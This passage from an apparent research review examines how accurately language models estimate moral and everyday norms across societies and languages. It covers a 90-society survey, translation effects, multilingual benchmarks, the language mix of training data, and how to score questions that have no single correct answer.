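The estimates of −0.4, 0 and 0.4 put the societies in the right order but shrink the differences between them to 0.4 times their true size. The estimates of 0, 1 and −1 have the right spread but rank C, the most permissive society, as the strictest. Someone who wanted to know which of two societies is stricter could rely on the first set of estimates but not the second.

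The real models had both problems:

| Model | Compression | Cross-cultural correlation | Correlation across scenarios within a society | Respondents further from their society's average than the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.83 | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.83 | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.87 | 58% |

On average, the differences between societies were less than half as large in the models' responses as in the survey. This confirmed one of the registered predictions for all three later models. However, each model exaggerated the differences for between 7% and 17% of scenarios. The cross-cultural correlations were also low. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro's correlation of 0.33 corresponds to about 11% of the variance between societies. Depending on the model, between 49% and 66% of the scenarios had a correlation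 below 0.30.

The correlations across scenarios within a society are much higher. They show that the models can tell which behaviours people in a given country object to more. This takes little knowledge of the country, because societies share so much of the ranking. *How we Mapped the Unwritten Rules of Human Behavior Across 90 Societies*, a post by the survey's researchers, reports that people everywhere care about not harming others, about dignity in formal situations and about behaviour that makes sense in its context. A model that gave every society the same sensible ranking would do well on this measure, and on the correlations that pool countries and topics in World Values Survey studies.

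The last column compares the models with individual people, as in the American study. The models again have the advantage of estimating averages while people give their own opinions, but here they no longer beat nearly everyone. Results varied widely between societies: GPT-5's estimates were closer to the average than 94% of respondents' ratings in one society and only 5% in another. Claude Opus 4.6 did best on this measure and had the smallest average error, 0.68 points against 0.85 to 0.93 for the others, but it had the lowest cross-cultural correlation. A model can therefore be close to the right answer in most countries and still be especially poor at estimating how they differ.

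All four models rated everyday behaviour as less acceptable than people did, by 0.19 points for Claude and up to 0.64 for GPT-5.4, which explains part of Claude's advantage. The table does not fairly rank the models, because they ran with different settings. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned before every answer, while GPT-5.4 never did.

### Whether the survey or the question is to blame

Sampling error in the survey makes the models look somewhat worse than they are, but it explains only part of the problem. Each society's average comes from a few dozen ratings per scenario and is partly chance, so even a model that gave the true averages would reach a correlation of only about 0.90. Eriksson and colleagues estimated this noise by splitting the respondents in each society into two halves and comparing them. Correcting for it and for random variation in the models' answers raised the cross-cultural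 correlations to between 0.26 and 0.40. Correcting the survey's spread for noise raised compression to between 0.47 and 0.54.

The wording of the question made little difference. Asking directly how appropriate a behaviour is in a society, or using a scale from 0 to 100, left compression between 0.41 and 0.55 for every model. Nor do the models simply avoid large numbers. Within a society, they spread their ratings across scenarios 1.33 to 1.58 times as widely as people did. They treated the gap between good and bad behaviour as larger than it is, and the gap between societies as smaller. (Whether the models lack the knowledge or fail to express it is a separate question.)

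A more serious concern is that the respondents were not nationally representative. On average, 70% of a society's sample were students, and the mean age was 28. Two checks make it less likely that this explains the low correlations. On three questions about values, such as belief in God, the societies' averages had correlations of between 0.73 and 0.85 with those from representative surveys. When the researchers asked GPT-5 specifically about university students, its cross-cultural correlation with the students' answers was 0.30, compared with 0.28 when they asked about people in general. Still, a representative survey of everyday norms would be better evidence than either check.

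A national average also leaves out disagreement within a country. *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) reports that people's judgements agreed less in same-country contexts than in close or distant ones, and interprets this as variation within cultures. So an estimate that matches the average Egyptian rating exactly may still be wrong about many Egyptians.

Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2026), in *Same flavours, different taste buds*, argue that differences in norms between societies are predictable. This matters for language models, which could only be expected to learn mostly random differences one by one. The theory uses how much moral concern a behaviour raises, what type of concern it is, and how sensitive each society is to that type. It predicted 76% of the variance in norms for 19 contentious behaviours. This figure seems to include differences between behaviours,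 which are easier to predict, and the behaviours are not everyday ones. The result suggests that there is a pattern to learn, but it doesn't show how closely anyone could predict everyday norms, such as attitudes to reading a newspaper at a party.

### Kissing, flirting and reading the newspaper

The low averages conceal large differences between behaviours. GPT-5's cross-cultural correlations, averaged over the ten situations for each behaviour, include the following:

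| Behaviour | Cross-cultural correlation |
|---|---|
| Kissing on the mouth | 0.62 |
| Flirting | 0.58 |
| Cursing or swearing | 0.42 |
| Listening to music on headphones | 0.31 |
| Arguing | 0.16 |
| Using a mobile phone | 0.12 |
| Reading the newspaper | 0.11 |
| Talking | 0.07 |

The other models produced much the same order. A model can therefore be used fairly well to judge where a couple should avoid kissing in public, but it is almost useless for judging where people object to talking.

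The behaviours near the top tend to be ones that a critic would call vulgar. The survey also asked participants what someone who disapproved of a behaviour would consider its main problem, for example that it is vulgar, that it is inconsiderate or that it makes no sense. The more often people chose "vulgar" over the other two, the higher the models' cross-cultural correlations. Societies disagree more about vulgar behaviour, which leaves more variation to detect, but this does not fully explain the link. After the researchers controlled for the size of the disagreement, the partial correlation was between 0.48 and 0.54 for the four models. The link with vulgarity was their second registered prediction, and it held for all three later models. The other two concerns showed no such positive link.

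People may write more openly about how countries differ over kissing than over newspapers, which would give models more to learn from. But the link with vulgarity rests on only 15 behaviours, and most of the ones that people call vulgar are about sex or swearing, so the link could be with romance instead.

### Development and the apparent Western advantage

Earlier studies found that models do better on rich Western countries, and the results of Eriksson and colleagues at first appear to fit that pattern. For each society, they computed a model's average error over the 150 scenarios, after removing any general tendency to rate that society too strictly or too leniently. Among the 85 societies with a Human Development Index score, which combines income, education and life expectancy, errors were smaller in more developed societies. The correlations ranged from −0.52 for GPT-5.4 to −0.77 for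 Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Two features of the norms themselves explain most of this. More developed societies tend to have norms closer to the world average, so a model that always predicted that average would make smaller errors there. Their average ratings also spread more widely, from clearly unacceptable to clearly acceptable. The models' ratings are widely spread for every society, so they fit these societies better. In a society whose average ratings lie close to the middle of the scale, widely spread ratings produce large errors even if the model ranks every behaviour correctly.

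When the researchers included development and both features in one regression, the link with development shrank to a standardised coefficient of −0.14 for GPT-5 and −0.17 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Claude Opus 4.6 (−0.05) and GPT-5.4 (0.15), it was no longer distinguishable from zero. Development may still matter. It correlates at 0.71 with how widely a society's ratings spread, so the regression cannot cleanly separate the two.

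Another analysis in the study's supplement measures how much of what is distinctive about a society the models reproduce. Suppose people in one country find eating on a bus one point less acceptable than the world average. If a model's estimate for that country is 0.25 points below the model's own world average, it has recovered a quarter of the difference. Across all scenarios, the models recovered on average between 18% and 29% of the differences for Western societies, 18% to 33% for African ones and 26% to 44% for Asian ones. By this measure, they were no better at reproducing what is distinctive about Western societies than about the others. Their estimates for the West may be better largely because Western norms are easier to guess.

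When the question named no society, the models' answers leaned Western. Three models gave answers closest to their own estimates for the United States, while those of Claude Opus 4.6 were closest to its estimates for Australia, with the United States second. The resemblance to the United States was weaker when the same answers were compared with what people had actually said, with the country ranking only between 4th and 24th closest of the 90 societies.

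### Change over time and local languages

Everyday norms also change. An earlier survey covered 120 of the scenarios in 26 of the societies between 2000 and 2003, so Eriksson and colleagues asked the models to estimate ratings both for the present and for twenty years earlier. The models got the direction of change right in 46% (GPT-5.4) to 65% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) of the scenarios. Always answering "more acceptable than before" would have been right for 56%. Some of the models' apparent knowledge was about scenarios involving headphones, which have become ordinary since 2003. Without those scenarios, only Gemini 3.1 Pro's estimates of change still correlated with the measured changes, at 0.35. The comparison is rough because the two surveys had different participants and their questionnaires were not identical.

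The main test used English prompts, although participants had answered in local languages. The researchers repeated it with translated prompts for 16 societies and 30 of the scenarios. The average error fell by only 0.02 to 0.11 points, and the cross-cultural correlations rose by 0.04 to 0.12. Compression improved more, rising from 0.46 to 0.58 for GPT-5 (about 23% of the way to 1) and from 0.41 to 0.82 for Claude Opus 4.6.

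Wider differences between countries are not necessarily more accurate. In a smaller test with Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey, the wider differences matched the real ones better for two of the models but not for the other two. Differences in translation don't affect the comparison between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, because people in both countries answered the same Arabic questionnaire. Their answers differed, but none of the four models reproduced the difference in either English or Arabic.

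## What changes when the question is asked in another language

In the 90-society study, translating the prompts into local languages improved the models' estimates of everyday norms only slightly. But changing the language can reverse a model's judgment of a single case. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) gives the example of wealthy parents who refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend, a recovering addict, unless she takes a paternity test. A model condemned the parents when given the story in English and sided with them when given a Chinese translation.

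When a model answers a question differently in English and Chinese, it may have learned English speakers' norms from English text and Chinese norms from Chinese text. But it may instead have understood the Chinese version less well and missed a detail that mattered, or understood both versions and reasoned differently in Chinese, for example more briefly, without using any norm particular to China.

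The verdict changes in the same way in each case, so the change doesn't show which of these happened. Even a match with Chinese opinion would be weak evidence, because a model that misread the story and picked one of two verdicts at random would match the majority half the time. Better evidence would be a large set of questions on which the model's answers differ between languages as the societies do, plus a check that it understands both languages equally well. People's judgements also shift with language. Li and colleagues cite research on bilinguals, who often make more utilitarian choices when a dilemma is in a foreign language, even though their society is the same.

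### Moral directions in five languages

In an early study from 2022, Hämmerl and colleagues looked for the moral direction, the axis in a model's embeddings that runs from bad actions to good ones, in Arabic, Czech, German, English and Mandarin Chinese. They machine-translated the verbs and questions that define the axis, then applied the method to XLM-R, a single model trained on many languages, and to five separate models, one per language. All the models first had extra training on labelled sentence pairs in the languages concerned.

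The researchers then compared each model's scores with the online workers' ratings from the original English experiment:

| | English | Arabic | Czech | German | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Separate model for the language | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

The human ratings are the same in every column, so a lower correlation in Czech could mean either that a model learned distinctively Czech norms or that it handled Czech poorly. The separate Czech model was trained on 80 gigabytes of Czech, compared with 4.4 for XLM-R, so if Czech norms were lowering the score, its correlation should have been lower than XLM-R's. It was higher, which suggests that XLM-R's lower correlation came from handling Czech poorly.

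Film subtitles gave similar results. Hämmerl and colleagues scored English lines and their German or Czech translations, and for each comparison of models they read the 500 pairs with the largest differences. XLM-R scored "Pure poison" −0.69 in English and its German translation, "Pures Gift", 0.65, probably because *Gift*, the German for poison, looks like the English word for a present. "I'll strangle you!" scored −0.62 in English and 0.90 in German. Czech sentences containing *vrah* (murderer) were scored as good, perhaps because the word resembles the Russian for doctor. A researcher who saw only an average difference between English and German might well have mistaken it for a cultural difference.

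English also appeared to influence the other languages. In XLM-R, the correlation with the English scores was 0.95 for German and 0.94 for Chinese, compared with 0.89 and 0.91 between separate models. The languages agreed even more closely in a version of XLM-R trained to give a sentence and its translation similar embeddings. That training helps a model with translation, but it also removes most of the differences that could reflect local norms.

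Finally, the researchers gave the models the moral foundations questionnaire and compared the results with answers from Germany, the Czech Republic, the United States and China. None of the models reproduced the human pattern, even in which foundations mattered most. The comparison is weak, partly because most of the human samples came from universities and leaned left, and individuals in the three Western countries seemed to differ more than the national averages did. The researchers also had to reword many items because the models misread them. Still, the models' answers differed between languages, and those differences did not match the differences between the human samples.

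### Separating the story from the reasoning

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a researcher can give one an English story and tell it to reason in Chinese. Li and colleagues tested all four combinations of story language and reasoning language, using English and Chinese for each. Most earlier tests changed both at once.

The stories were 847 posts from the Reddit forum Am I the Asshole? and 1,048 dilemmas from a Chinese benchmark, rewritten in the same style. Language models translated each set into the other language. Nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1, completed all four conditions, deciding each time whether the person telling the story had acted wrongly. If B(story, reasoning) is the percentage of storytellers a model blames, then:

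**effect of reasoning language = ½ × (|B(English, Chinese) − B(English, English)| + |B(Chinese, Chinese) − B(Chinese, English)|)**

**effect of input language = ½ × (|B(Chinese, English) − B(English, English)| + |B(Chinese, Chinese) − B(English, Chinese)|)**

Each formula changes one language while holding the other fixed. Ernie 4.5, a Chinese model, had the following results on the Reddit posts:

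| | Told to reason in English | Told to reason in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| English story | 54.9% | 33.7% |
| Chinese story | 57.4% | 30.9% |

The blame rate is 21.2 and 26.5 points lower in the right column than in the left, so the reasoning effect is about 24 points. The rows differ by only 2.5 and 2.8 points, so the input effect is less than 3 points.

Across all nine models, Li and colleagues report an average reasoning effect of 7.2 points and an average input effect of 3.5 on the Reddit posts, and 6.9 and 3.3 on the Chinese dilemmas. They conclude that the language of the reasoning matters about twice as much. But the blame rates they list for each model give averages of 11.3 and 7.2 points on the Reddit posts, and 6.2 and 2.0 on the Chinese dilemmas. The reasoning effect is larger in both sets of averages, but the factor of two is approximate.

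It also applies only to the overall blame rate, which stays the same if equal numbers of verdicts change in each direction. When Li and colleagues counted individual changes, the language of the story mattered at least as much as the language of the reasoning. On the Reddit posts, switching either one changed about 18% of verdicts on average. On the Chinese dilemmas, switching the story's language changed 16% and switching the reasoning's language changed 13%. So Chinese reasoning tended to make verdicts more lenient, while a Chinese story changed many verdicts in no consistent direction. That second pattern could come from misunderstanding, translation errors, or the ordinary sensitivity to wording that models also show within one language.

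It is less clear whether the reasoning effect comes from language. To get Chinese reasoning, the researchers told each model that it was "a native Chinese speaker who thinks exclusively in Chinese", which assigns a persona as well as a language. Models also did not always obey the English equivalent. The researchers found that Ernie never reasoned in English about the Chinese versions of the Chinese dilemmas. Yet it blamed 43.6% of storytellers when told to be an English speaker and 31.5% when told to be a Chinese speaker. Its reasoning was in Chinese both times, so the persona or the language of the final answer must have caused the difference. Among the six models that nearly always obeyed, the reasoning effect was 5.2 points and the input effect was 3.5.

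Li and colleagues estimated how strongly each moral foundation in a story predicted blame, and ranked the foundations for each model and condition. The rankings changed little when the models reasoned in Chinese (the average correlation was 0.88), so the models mostly judged less harshly by the same priorities rather than applying Chinese norms. Their reasoning in Chinese was also about a quarter as long, and shorter reasoning went with more lenient verdicts, which could explain part of the shift without any change of norms.

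Individual cases can look quite different. In one Reddit post, a married couple staying with relatives showered together, and the hosts asked them to stop. When everything was in English, a model blamed the host for imposing on guests who were under great stress. When everything was in Chinese, it supported her, partly because, it said, shared bathing can be awkward in "Chinese family culture", although nothing in the post suggests a Chinese family. Using Chinese does seem to have introduced a claim about another society's norms here. But Li and colleagues chose the case because the shift was large. They also compared verdicts on these posts with those of Reddit users, so the study can't show whether people in China would agree with the model.

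### National surveys in national languages

In *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) did have answers from the societies concerned. They took 13 questions that appear in both the World Values Survey and the similar European Values Study, on whether things such as divorce, bribery and political violence can be justified. They asked GPT-4o-mini each question ten times in every language the surveys had used, without telling it to answer as a person from any country.

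To get a score for a country, they weighted the model's answers by the share of questionnaires completed in each language:

**Canada's score = 0.77 × answer in English + 0.23 × answer in French**

They then measured how far apart each pair of countries was, once with the survey answers and once with the model's:

**distance = √(average over the questions of (country A's score − country B's score)²)**

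The answers varied a good deal between languages, and languages with similar answers did not clearly belong to the same family. This variation did not preserve the differences between countries. WEIRD countries moved closer to much of the rest of the world in the model's answers. Distances within each of these two groups tended to grow slightly, except between countries that share a language.

The model condemned bribery, tax cheating and similar offences in nearly every language, more harshly than most publics do. On abortion, divorce, homosexuality, euthanasia and casual sex, its answers clustered in the range typical of WEIRD countries, whatever the language. Its answers on political violence varied across languages from rejection to partial acceptance, although people nearly everywhere reject it. Vicario and colleagues suggest that the model may interpret the phrase differently across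 languages, for example as more or less severe violence. If so, some of the variation reflects differences in interpretation rather than in values.

The study covers only 13 questions and one small, older-generation model, GPT-4o-mini. Its prompts also don't mention a country, so the model might contain more information about Jordanian opinion than its Arabic answers show.

Its method can't distinguish between countries that used the same questionnaire language, however good the model is. Egypt, Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon, Libya, Morocco and Tunisia all used Arabic questionnaires, so all seven receive the same score on every question. Twelve Spanish-speaking countries and territories in the Americas also share a score. English accounts for 86% of Kenya's score and 98% of the United States' score. A single English answer can't be right about both countries, because Pew found that a larger share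 of Americans than Kenyans condemn extramarital affairs.

A single country can also have several languages. People in the Philippines answered in seven, and the speakers of each may have norms that a national average hides. Language is therefore a rough substitute for society, and a question in Arabic about what Jordanians think is much more specific than the same question with no country named.

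### What translation does to a moral test

Researchers often test a model in another language by translating an English benchmark. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *MET*, object that the translated benchmark is still set in America. A story about Thanksgiving or a meal at Wendy's, an American hamburger chain, is still about Americans when translated into Korean or Hindi. A model may reasonably judge it by American norms, so its answer shows little about whether it knows Korean ones.

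Translating a benchmark also leaves its answer key unchanged. The labels in ETHICS, for example, record what workers in the United States, Canada and Britain thought. Where most Koreans would answer differently, a translated version would mark a model wrong for agreeing with them. Single words also cause problems, such as the Japanese verb used for both protecting a child and obeying a rule.

Translators can adapt the setting, but then the two versions differ in more than language. In the Chinese versions of Li and colleagues' Reddit posts, YouTube became the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu and a text message became a WeChat message. These changes could account for part of the input effect. When Li and colleagues repeated the Reddit experiment on eight of the models using Google Translate, the input effect was 3.4 points and the reasoning effect was 7.8, so the choice of translator does not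 seem to explain the main result.

Lee and colleagues deliberately adapt the setting in their benchmark, MCLASH, which starts from 345 long English dilemmas about high-stakes decisions. A language model rewrote them for Chinese, Hindi, Korean, Malay and Spanish speakers, and native speakers corrected the results. In the Korean version, for instance, Amazon might become Naver or Kakao. The team discarded stories that made no sense in the new setting, which left 264 in Chinese and 330 in Malay. Including the English originals, the benchmark has 1,852 situations, each with five descriptions of a character.

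A model has to decide whether an action is acceptable to a character whose values are described, and can answer yes, no or ambiguous. In one English dilemma, a fire chief in Oregon thought he could take home wood from trees that off-duty firefighters had cut down. The character cares equally about ethical conduct in public service and forgiving honest mistakes. The correct answer to whether punishing the chief is acceptable is therefore "ambiguous", and answering "yes" ignores the value the character places on forgiveness.

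The correct answer depends on the character's stated priorities, not on what Oregonians or Koreans think. MCLASH is therefore a good test of whether a model can follow a moral argument in Korean, but it doesn't test whether the model knows Korean norms, even though the stories use local companies and names. The instructions for adapting the stories required each rewritten version to keep the values at stake in the English one, so a conflict that arises in Korea but not in America could not enter the benchmark through adaptation.

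### Choosing moral grounds before judging

MET is also the name of a prompting method that Lee and colleagues tested on the benchmark. It has two steps:

1. The model reads a list of 37 "grounds", such as deontology, care ethics, weighing harms against benefits, and respect for institutions, and selects the ones most relevant to the situation.
2. It reasons with the selected grounds in the user's language and gives an answer.

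The philosopher Peter Railton, a co-author, helped compile the list. Models often used only some of the grounds they had selected. In a small sample that annotators checked, Qwen3-4B used an average of 52% of them in English and 32% in Chinese. The team therefore added a training stage called MET-D. A language model wrote 500 new dilemmas per language, in which the characters' priorities determined the right answer. The model being trained worked through these dilemmas, and the team then trained it on its own reasoning from the attempts that reached the right answer.

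The scores below are macro-F1 on MCLASH, the average of the F1 scores for the three possible answers, multiplied by 100:

| Model | Ordinary prompt | MET | MET-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 58.8 | 58.8 | 62.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.7 | 61.3 | 64.0 |
| Gemma3-4B | 61.0 | 57.1 | 64.8 |

The two-step prompt alone barely helped the Qwen models and made Gemma worse. The training helped all three models, and helped each more in Korean, Hindi and Malay than in English, Chinese and Spanish. Most of the improvement doesn't depend on the grounds, since the trained Qwen3-4B reached 61.4 without them. All three models are small, so the results may not hold for the leading ones.

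One experiment isolates the effect of reasoning in another language better than a comparison of verdicts can. Qwen3-4B rarely reasoned in the language of the question unless that language was English or Chinese. When Lee and colleagues forced it to, its average score fell by 2.2 points. The questions and correct answers had not changed, and the new errors would be wrong under any society's norms, so the model was reasoning less well. This drop accounts for about half of the 4-point gain from MET-D, because the ordinary prompt in the table already forced the model to reason in the user's language. Compared with the unforced model, MET-D gains about 2 points, and users also get reasoning they can read and check.

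Lee and colleagues think culture explains why different grounds helped most in different languages. Contractarianism, which derives moral duties from agreement, helped in Korean and Chinese, and they connect this with a Confucian view of obligations as mutual. This interpretation is doubtful because the right answers depend on the characters, not on Korean or Chinese opinion. It also fits poorly with another of their results. Training in Korean raised the Hindi score by 2.1 points, and training in Hindi raised the Korean score by the same amount. Training in Chinese raised the Korean score by only 0.8 points, and training in Korean slightly lowered the Chinese score. Korean and Hindi have similar word order but no shared Confucian tradition, so the gains between them probably came from linguistic similarity.

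### Trolley problems, moral reasoning in steps and the morals of stories

*Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin and colleagues, 2025) asks models in several languages to choose which of two groups a runaway vehicle will kill. The choices are easy to count and to compare with people's, but a choice alone does not show whether the model misread the problem or weighed the lives differently. UniMoral, which Kumar and Jurgens introduced in 2025, treats moral reasoning as a series of stages and asks for more than a final choice. Li and colleagues report that both projects found differences between languages, and Lee and colleagues criticise both for translating scenarios directly.

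Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, ask models for the moral of a story, a question with no correct answer. Their example is Aesop's fable in which a hardworking ant refuses to feed a grasshopper. One reader may conclude that hard work pays off, and another that those who have plenty should share. A model has to find a lesson in the events by itself, which is closer to how people encounter values in daily life than solving a trolley problem.

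Wu and Piper took plot summaries of 14 novels from 14 countries and machine-translated each into all 14 languages. For each story in each language, three people living in the matching country each wrote a moral, for a total of 588. Seven models did the same task and were told to answer as a native speaker from that country. Wu and Piper then compared the morals by embedding similarity.

The story morals that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote were more similar to individual people's morals than two people's morals in the same language were to each other. But the morals from these and most of the other models varied less across languages than people's did. For one story, the word "justice" appeared in GPT-4o's moral in 12 of the 14 languages. Two small models' morals varied more than people's, probably because they were poor. Writing the prompt in the local language made GPT-4o's morals even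 more alike across languages and Gemini's somewhat less alike, but both still varied less than people's.

Language models vary less than people in the morals they draw from stories, but most of the missing variety may not be cultural. The average similarity between two people's morals was 0.42 when they wrote in different languages and only 0.011 higher when they wrote in the same one, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.054). Readers disagreed almost as much within a language as across languages. A model that gives everyone a similar, broadly acceptable moral will therefore vary less than people do, even if it has lost nothing specific to any country.

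In a survey of more than 2,100 choices between two morals, people from the same countries still consistently preferred GPT-4o's morals to those written by people. They also slightly preferred human morals from their own country to those from elsewhere. Developers who judged a model by such preferences alone would have little reason to notice that it offered much the same lesson in every language.

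## Why culture-dependent moral knowledge lags

Language models predict quite well which behaviours Americans object to most, but they are poor at predicting which societies object to a given behaviour more than others. In the 90-society survey of everyday norms, the best model's cross-cultural correlation was only 0.33. Possible causes include the training text, the people who design and label the data, the use of countries as stand-ins for cultures, the lack of a single correct answer, and training on human preferences. Several of these could act together, but they would produce different errors, so existing results can help to separate them.

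### What the web contains

Most language models learn largely from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. English usually makes up nearly half of a month's crawl, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). Its share is similar when websites are counted instead of pages. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* lists English at 49.5% in August 2026, followed by Spanish at 6.0% and German at 5.9%.

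Gujarati has about 65.5 million native speakers but only 0.0127% of the pages in a 2026 crawl, and Amharic has about 35 million but only 0.0046%. These figures come from Keenable's automatically generated report *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*. Its page shares are from Common Crawl's statistics, but its speaker counts have not yet been fully checked. If Gujarati's share of pages matched its speakers' share of the world population, it would be roughly sixty times as large.

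The imbalance can grow when developers turn the crawl into training data. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that mC4, a multilingual collection of web text, has 2.7 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English and only 600,000 of Javanese, a language with tens of millions of speakers in Indonesia. Few developers publish the mix of languages they use, so *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) estimates it by having models generate random text and counting the languages in it. By this estimate, widely used open models were trained on a much higher share of English than Common Crawl contains.

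A model could still learn Indonesian or Jamaican norms from English text, and for some regions it mostly has to. *FineWeb-CLaR* (2026) examines FineWeb, a filtered version of Common Crawl made for training models. In the full collection, the Caribbean has 66.5 million documents in English and 3.6 million, about 5% of the total, in the region's other main languages. Saint-Martin has 562 documents in French. Some of the English text is local, since Jamaicans and Barbadians write in English, but much of a model's training text about other places may come from visitors.

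A group's presence online affects what kind of knowledge a model can pick up about it. In *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs*, Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) borrow the distinction between thin and thick descriptions from anthropology. A thin description reports from outside how a group behaves. A thick description also includes how its members understand the situation and why they act as they do. "Egyptians leave food on the plate" is thin, and someone who has read only that can't tell whether the custom applies at a picnic with cousins. Adilazuarda and colleagues argue that groups with little presence online are more likely to appear there in thin descriptions by outsiders.

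If the amount of text were the main cause, models should favour English-speaking countries by default and also know more about them. There is strong evidence that they favour these countries by default. In *The Culture Within*, three models gave advice about everyday situations without being told the country. Their advice matched the documented norms of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States 22 to 26 percentage points more often than those of other countries. Naming the country cut this lead to between 7 and 9 points.

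The evidence for a difference in knowledge is weaker. In the 90-society study, models recovered no more of what is distinctive about Western societies than about African or Asian ones, even though their training data presumably contains far more text about the West. The amount of text seems to explain a model's assumptions when a prompt names no country better than it explains the model's knowledge of a named country.

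### Norms that nobody writes down

The kind of text may matter more than the amount. People rarely write down a norm that everyone around them follows, because readers already know it and nobody has broken it. A rough formula for how often a norm comes up in writing is:

**mentions = occasions × share of occasions on which someone breaks the norm × chance that anyone writes about it**

Suppose two cities each have a million bus journeys a day. In the first, which has the stricter norm against loud phone calls, one passenger in a thousand makes one, and in the second one in ten does. If one in a hundred of these calls leads to a complaint online, the first city produces 10 complaints a day and the second produces 1,000. A model that treated complaints as a sign of disapproval would wrongly rank the second city as stricter.

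Cultures also differ in how openly people state their expectations. Pawar, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Survey of Cultural Awareness in Language Models*, distinguish low-context communication, where people put their meaning into words, from high-context communication, where they rely on shared history, gestures and relationships. Their example is the Japanese *haragei*, or "belly talk", which depends on things both sides understand without saying them. A model that learns only from text misses most of this. Adilazuarda and colleagues cite a related failure, in which ChatGPT had learned only a simplified version of the conventions for Hindi pronouns, where the right word for "you" depends on who is speaking to whom.

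This explanation fits the 90-society study, where models tracked differences between societies over kissing far better than differences over talking. It could also explain why extra Western text helps so little, since Americans don't write down their unspoken rules either. But the 90-society study wasn't designed to test this explanation, and kissing differs from talking in other ways. A direct test would count how often a collection of text describes each norm in each country, then check whether models do better where descriptions are common, holding constant the total amount of text about the country. Labels for culture, language and region like those in *FineWeb-CLaR* would make this count easier.

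### Who designs and labels the data

American crowd workers wrote most of the large English collections of norms, and nothing in the data marks their judgements as American. Hiring annotators in other countries corrects the labels but does not change the questions. Liu and colleagues found that researchers generally consult native speakers throughout data collection, from annotation to quality checks, but seldom consult the wider community when they design the task.

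The effect is visible in the topics researchers study. Adilazuarda and colleagues point out that the choice of groups in this research follows Western debates about diversity and inclusion, so race and gender receive a lot of attention and caste very little. Someone designing a test in Chennai might well include questions about who may eat with or marry whom, which would be missing from an American test translated into Tamil. Of the 55 papers that represented culture through particular topics, 25 used emotions and values, for which surveys such as the World Values Survey offer ready-made questions. None dealt with kinship or concepts of time. No one had tested whether models know which topics people in a culture consider worth discussing.

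The choice of annotators, however, can't account for much of the missing knowledge. Labelled datasets are tiny compared with the text that models learn from first. In the 90-society survey, local people gave the ratings and the models still did badly, so foreign labels did not cause those low scores. The choice of annotators better explains why the problem stayed hidden for so long, because a model with American defaults scores well when Americans write both the questions and the answer key.

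### Countries in place of cultures

Adilazuarda and colleagues reviewed 90 papers on culture in language models, published between 2020 and 2024, and found none that explicitly defined culture. The papers relied on proxies, measurable features that stand in for culture. Region was the most common (37 papers), followed by language (35), and 17 papers used both. Country is a convenient proxy because surveys and etiquette guides are organised by country, but people also belong to religions, professions, classes and generations, and which of these matters depends on the situation. Even simple food customs can vary within a country. Liu and colleagues note that tofu pudding is typically sweet in southern China and salty in the north.

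Pew Research Center's figures give a rough idea of how much a country's name reveals about its people. Count "morally unacceptable" as 1 and any other answer as 0. If *p* is the share of a country's adults who answer "unacceptable", the variance of answers within that country is *p*(1 − *p*). For two countries of equal weight,

**share of the variance that lies between countries = ((*p*₁ − *p*₂) ÷ 2)² ÷ (*m*(1 − *m*))**

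where *m* is the average of *p*₁ and *p*₂. The rest of the variance is among people of the same country. The table applies this to the countries furthest apart on each behaviour:

| Behaviour | Countries compared | Between countries | Within countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality | Sweden 5%, Nigeria 96% | 83% | 17% |
| Abortion | Sweden 5%, Indonesia 93% | 77% | 23% |
| Gambling | Canada 27%, Indonesia 89% | 39% | 61% |
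| Contraceptives | Sweden 1%, India 48% | 30% | 70% |
| Extramarital affairs | France 53%, Indonesia 92% | 19% | 81% |

Even for the most extreme pair of countries, most of the disagreement about gambling is among people in the same country. For less extreme pairs, the difference between countries accounts for a much smaller share of the variance. In Kenya 30% of people call divorce unacceptable and in India 65% do, but this large gap accounts for only 12% of the variance. Homosexuality and abortion are exceptions, and they are also among the examples that people most often use to show how far societies differ.

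A system that knows only a user's country should be very cautious about inferring that user's views on most subjects. Disagreement within a country does not by itself cause a model to get the country's average wrong, but it could if the people who write online differ from everyone else. A model might then learn the norms of young, educated city-dwellers and report them as national ones. The 90-society study partly tests this, because its respondents were mostly students. If the models had mainly learned the norms of educated young people, they should have done well on this sample. They did not, and asking GPT-5 specifically about students hardly helped.

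Adilazuarda and colleagues call comparing one non-Western country with "the West" sociologically problematic, because the West has just as many cultural groups as anywhere else. They still accept the comparison as a practical way to show that models neglect non-Western practices.

### Questions without one right answer

Many culture-dependent questions have a correct answer once the place is specified. Liu and colleagues give the example of a rotating tropical storm off the coast, which people call a hurricane in the United States and a typhoon in Korea. On moral questions, the public is often divided even within one place, and accuracy, the usual score, cannot represent this division.

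Suppose that 60% of a country's people accept something and 40% reject it. A benchmark with majority labels records "acceptable" as correct. A model that always answers "acceptable" scores 100% on this item. A model that answers in proportion to public opinion scores 60%, although its answers contain more information about the country. Replacing the majority label with the answer of a randomly chosen citizen does not help. The first model then agrees with the citizen 60% of the time, and the second agrees

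**0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52**

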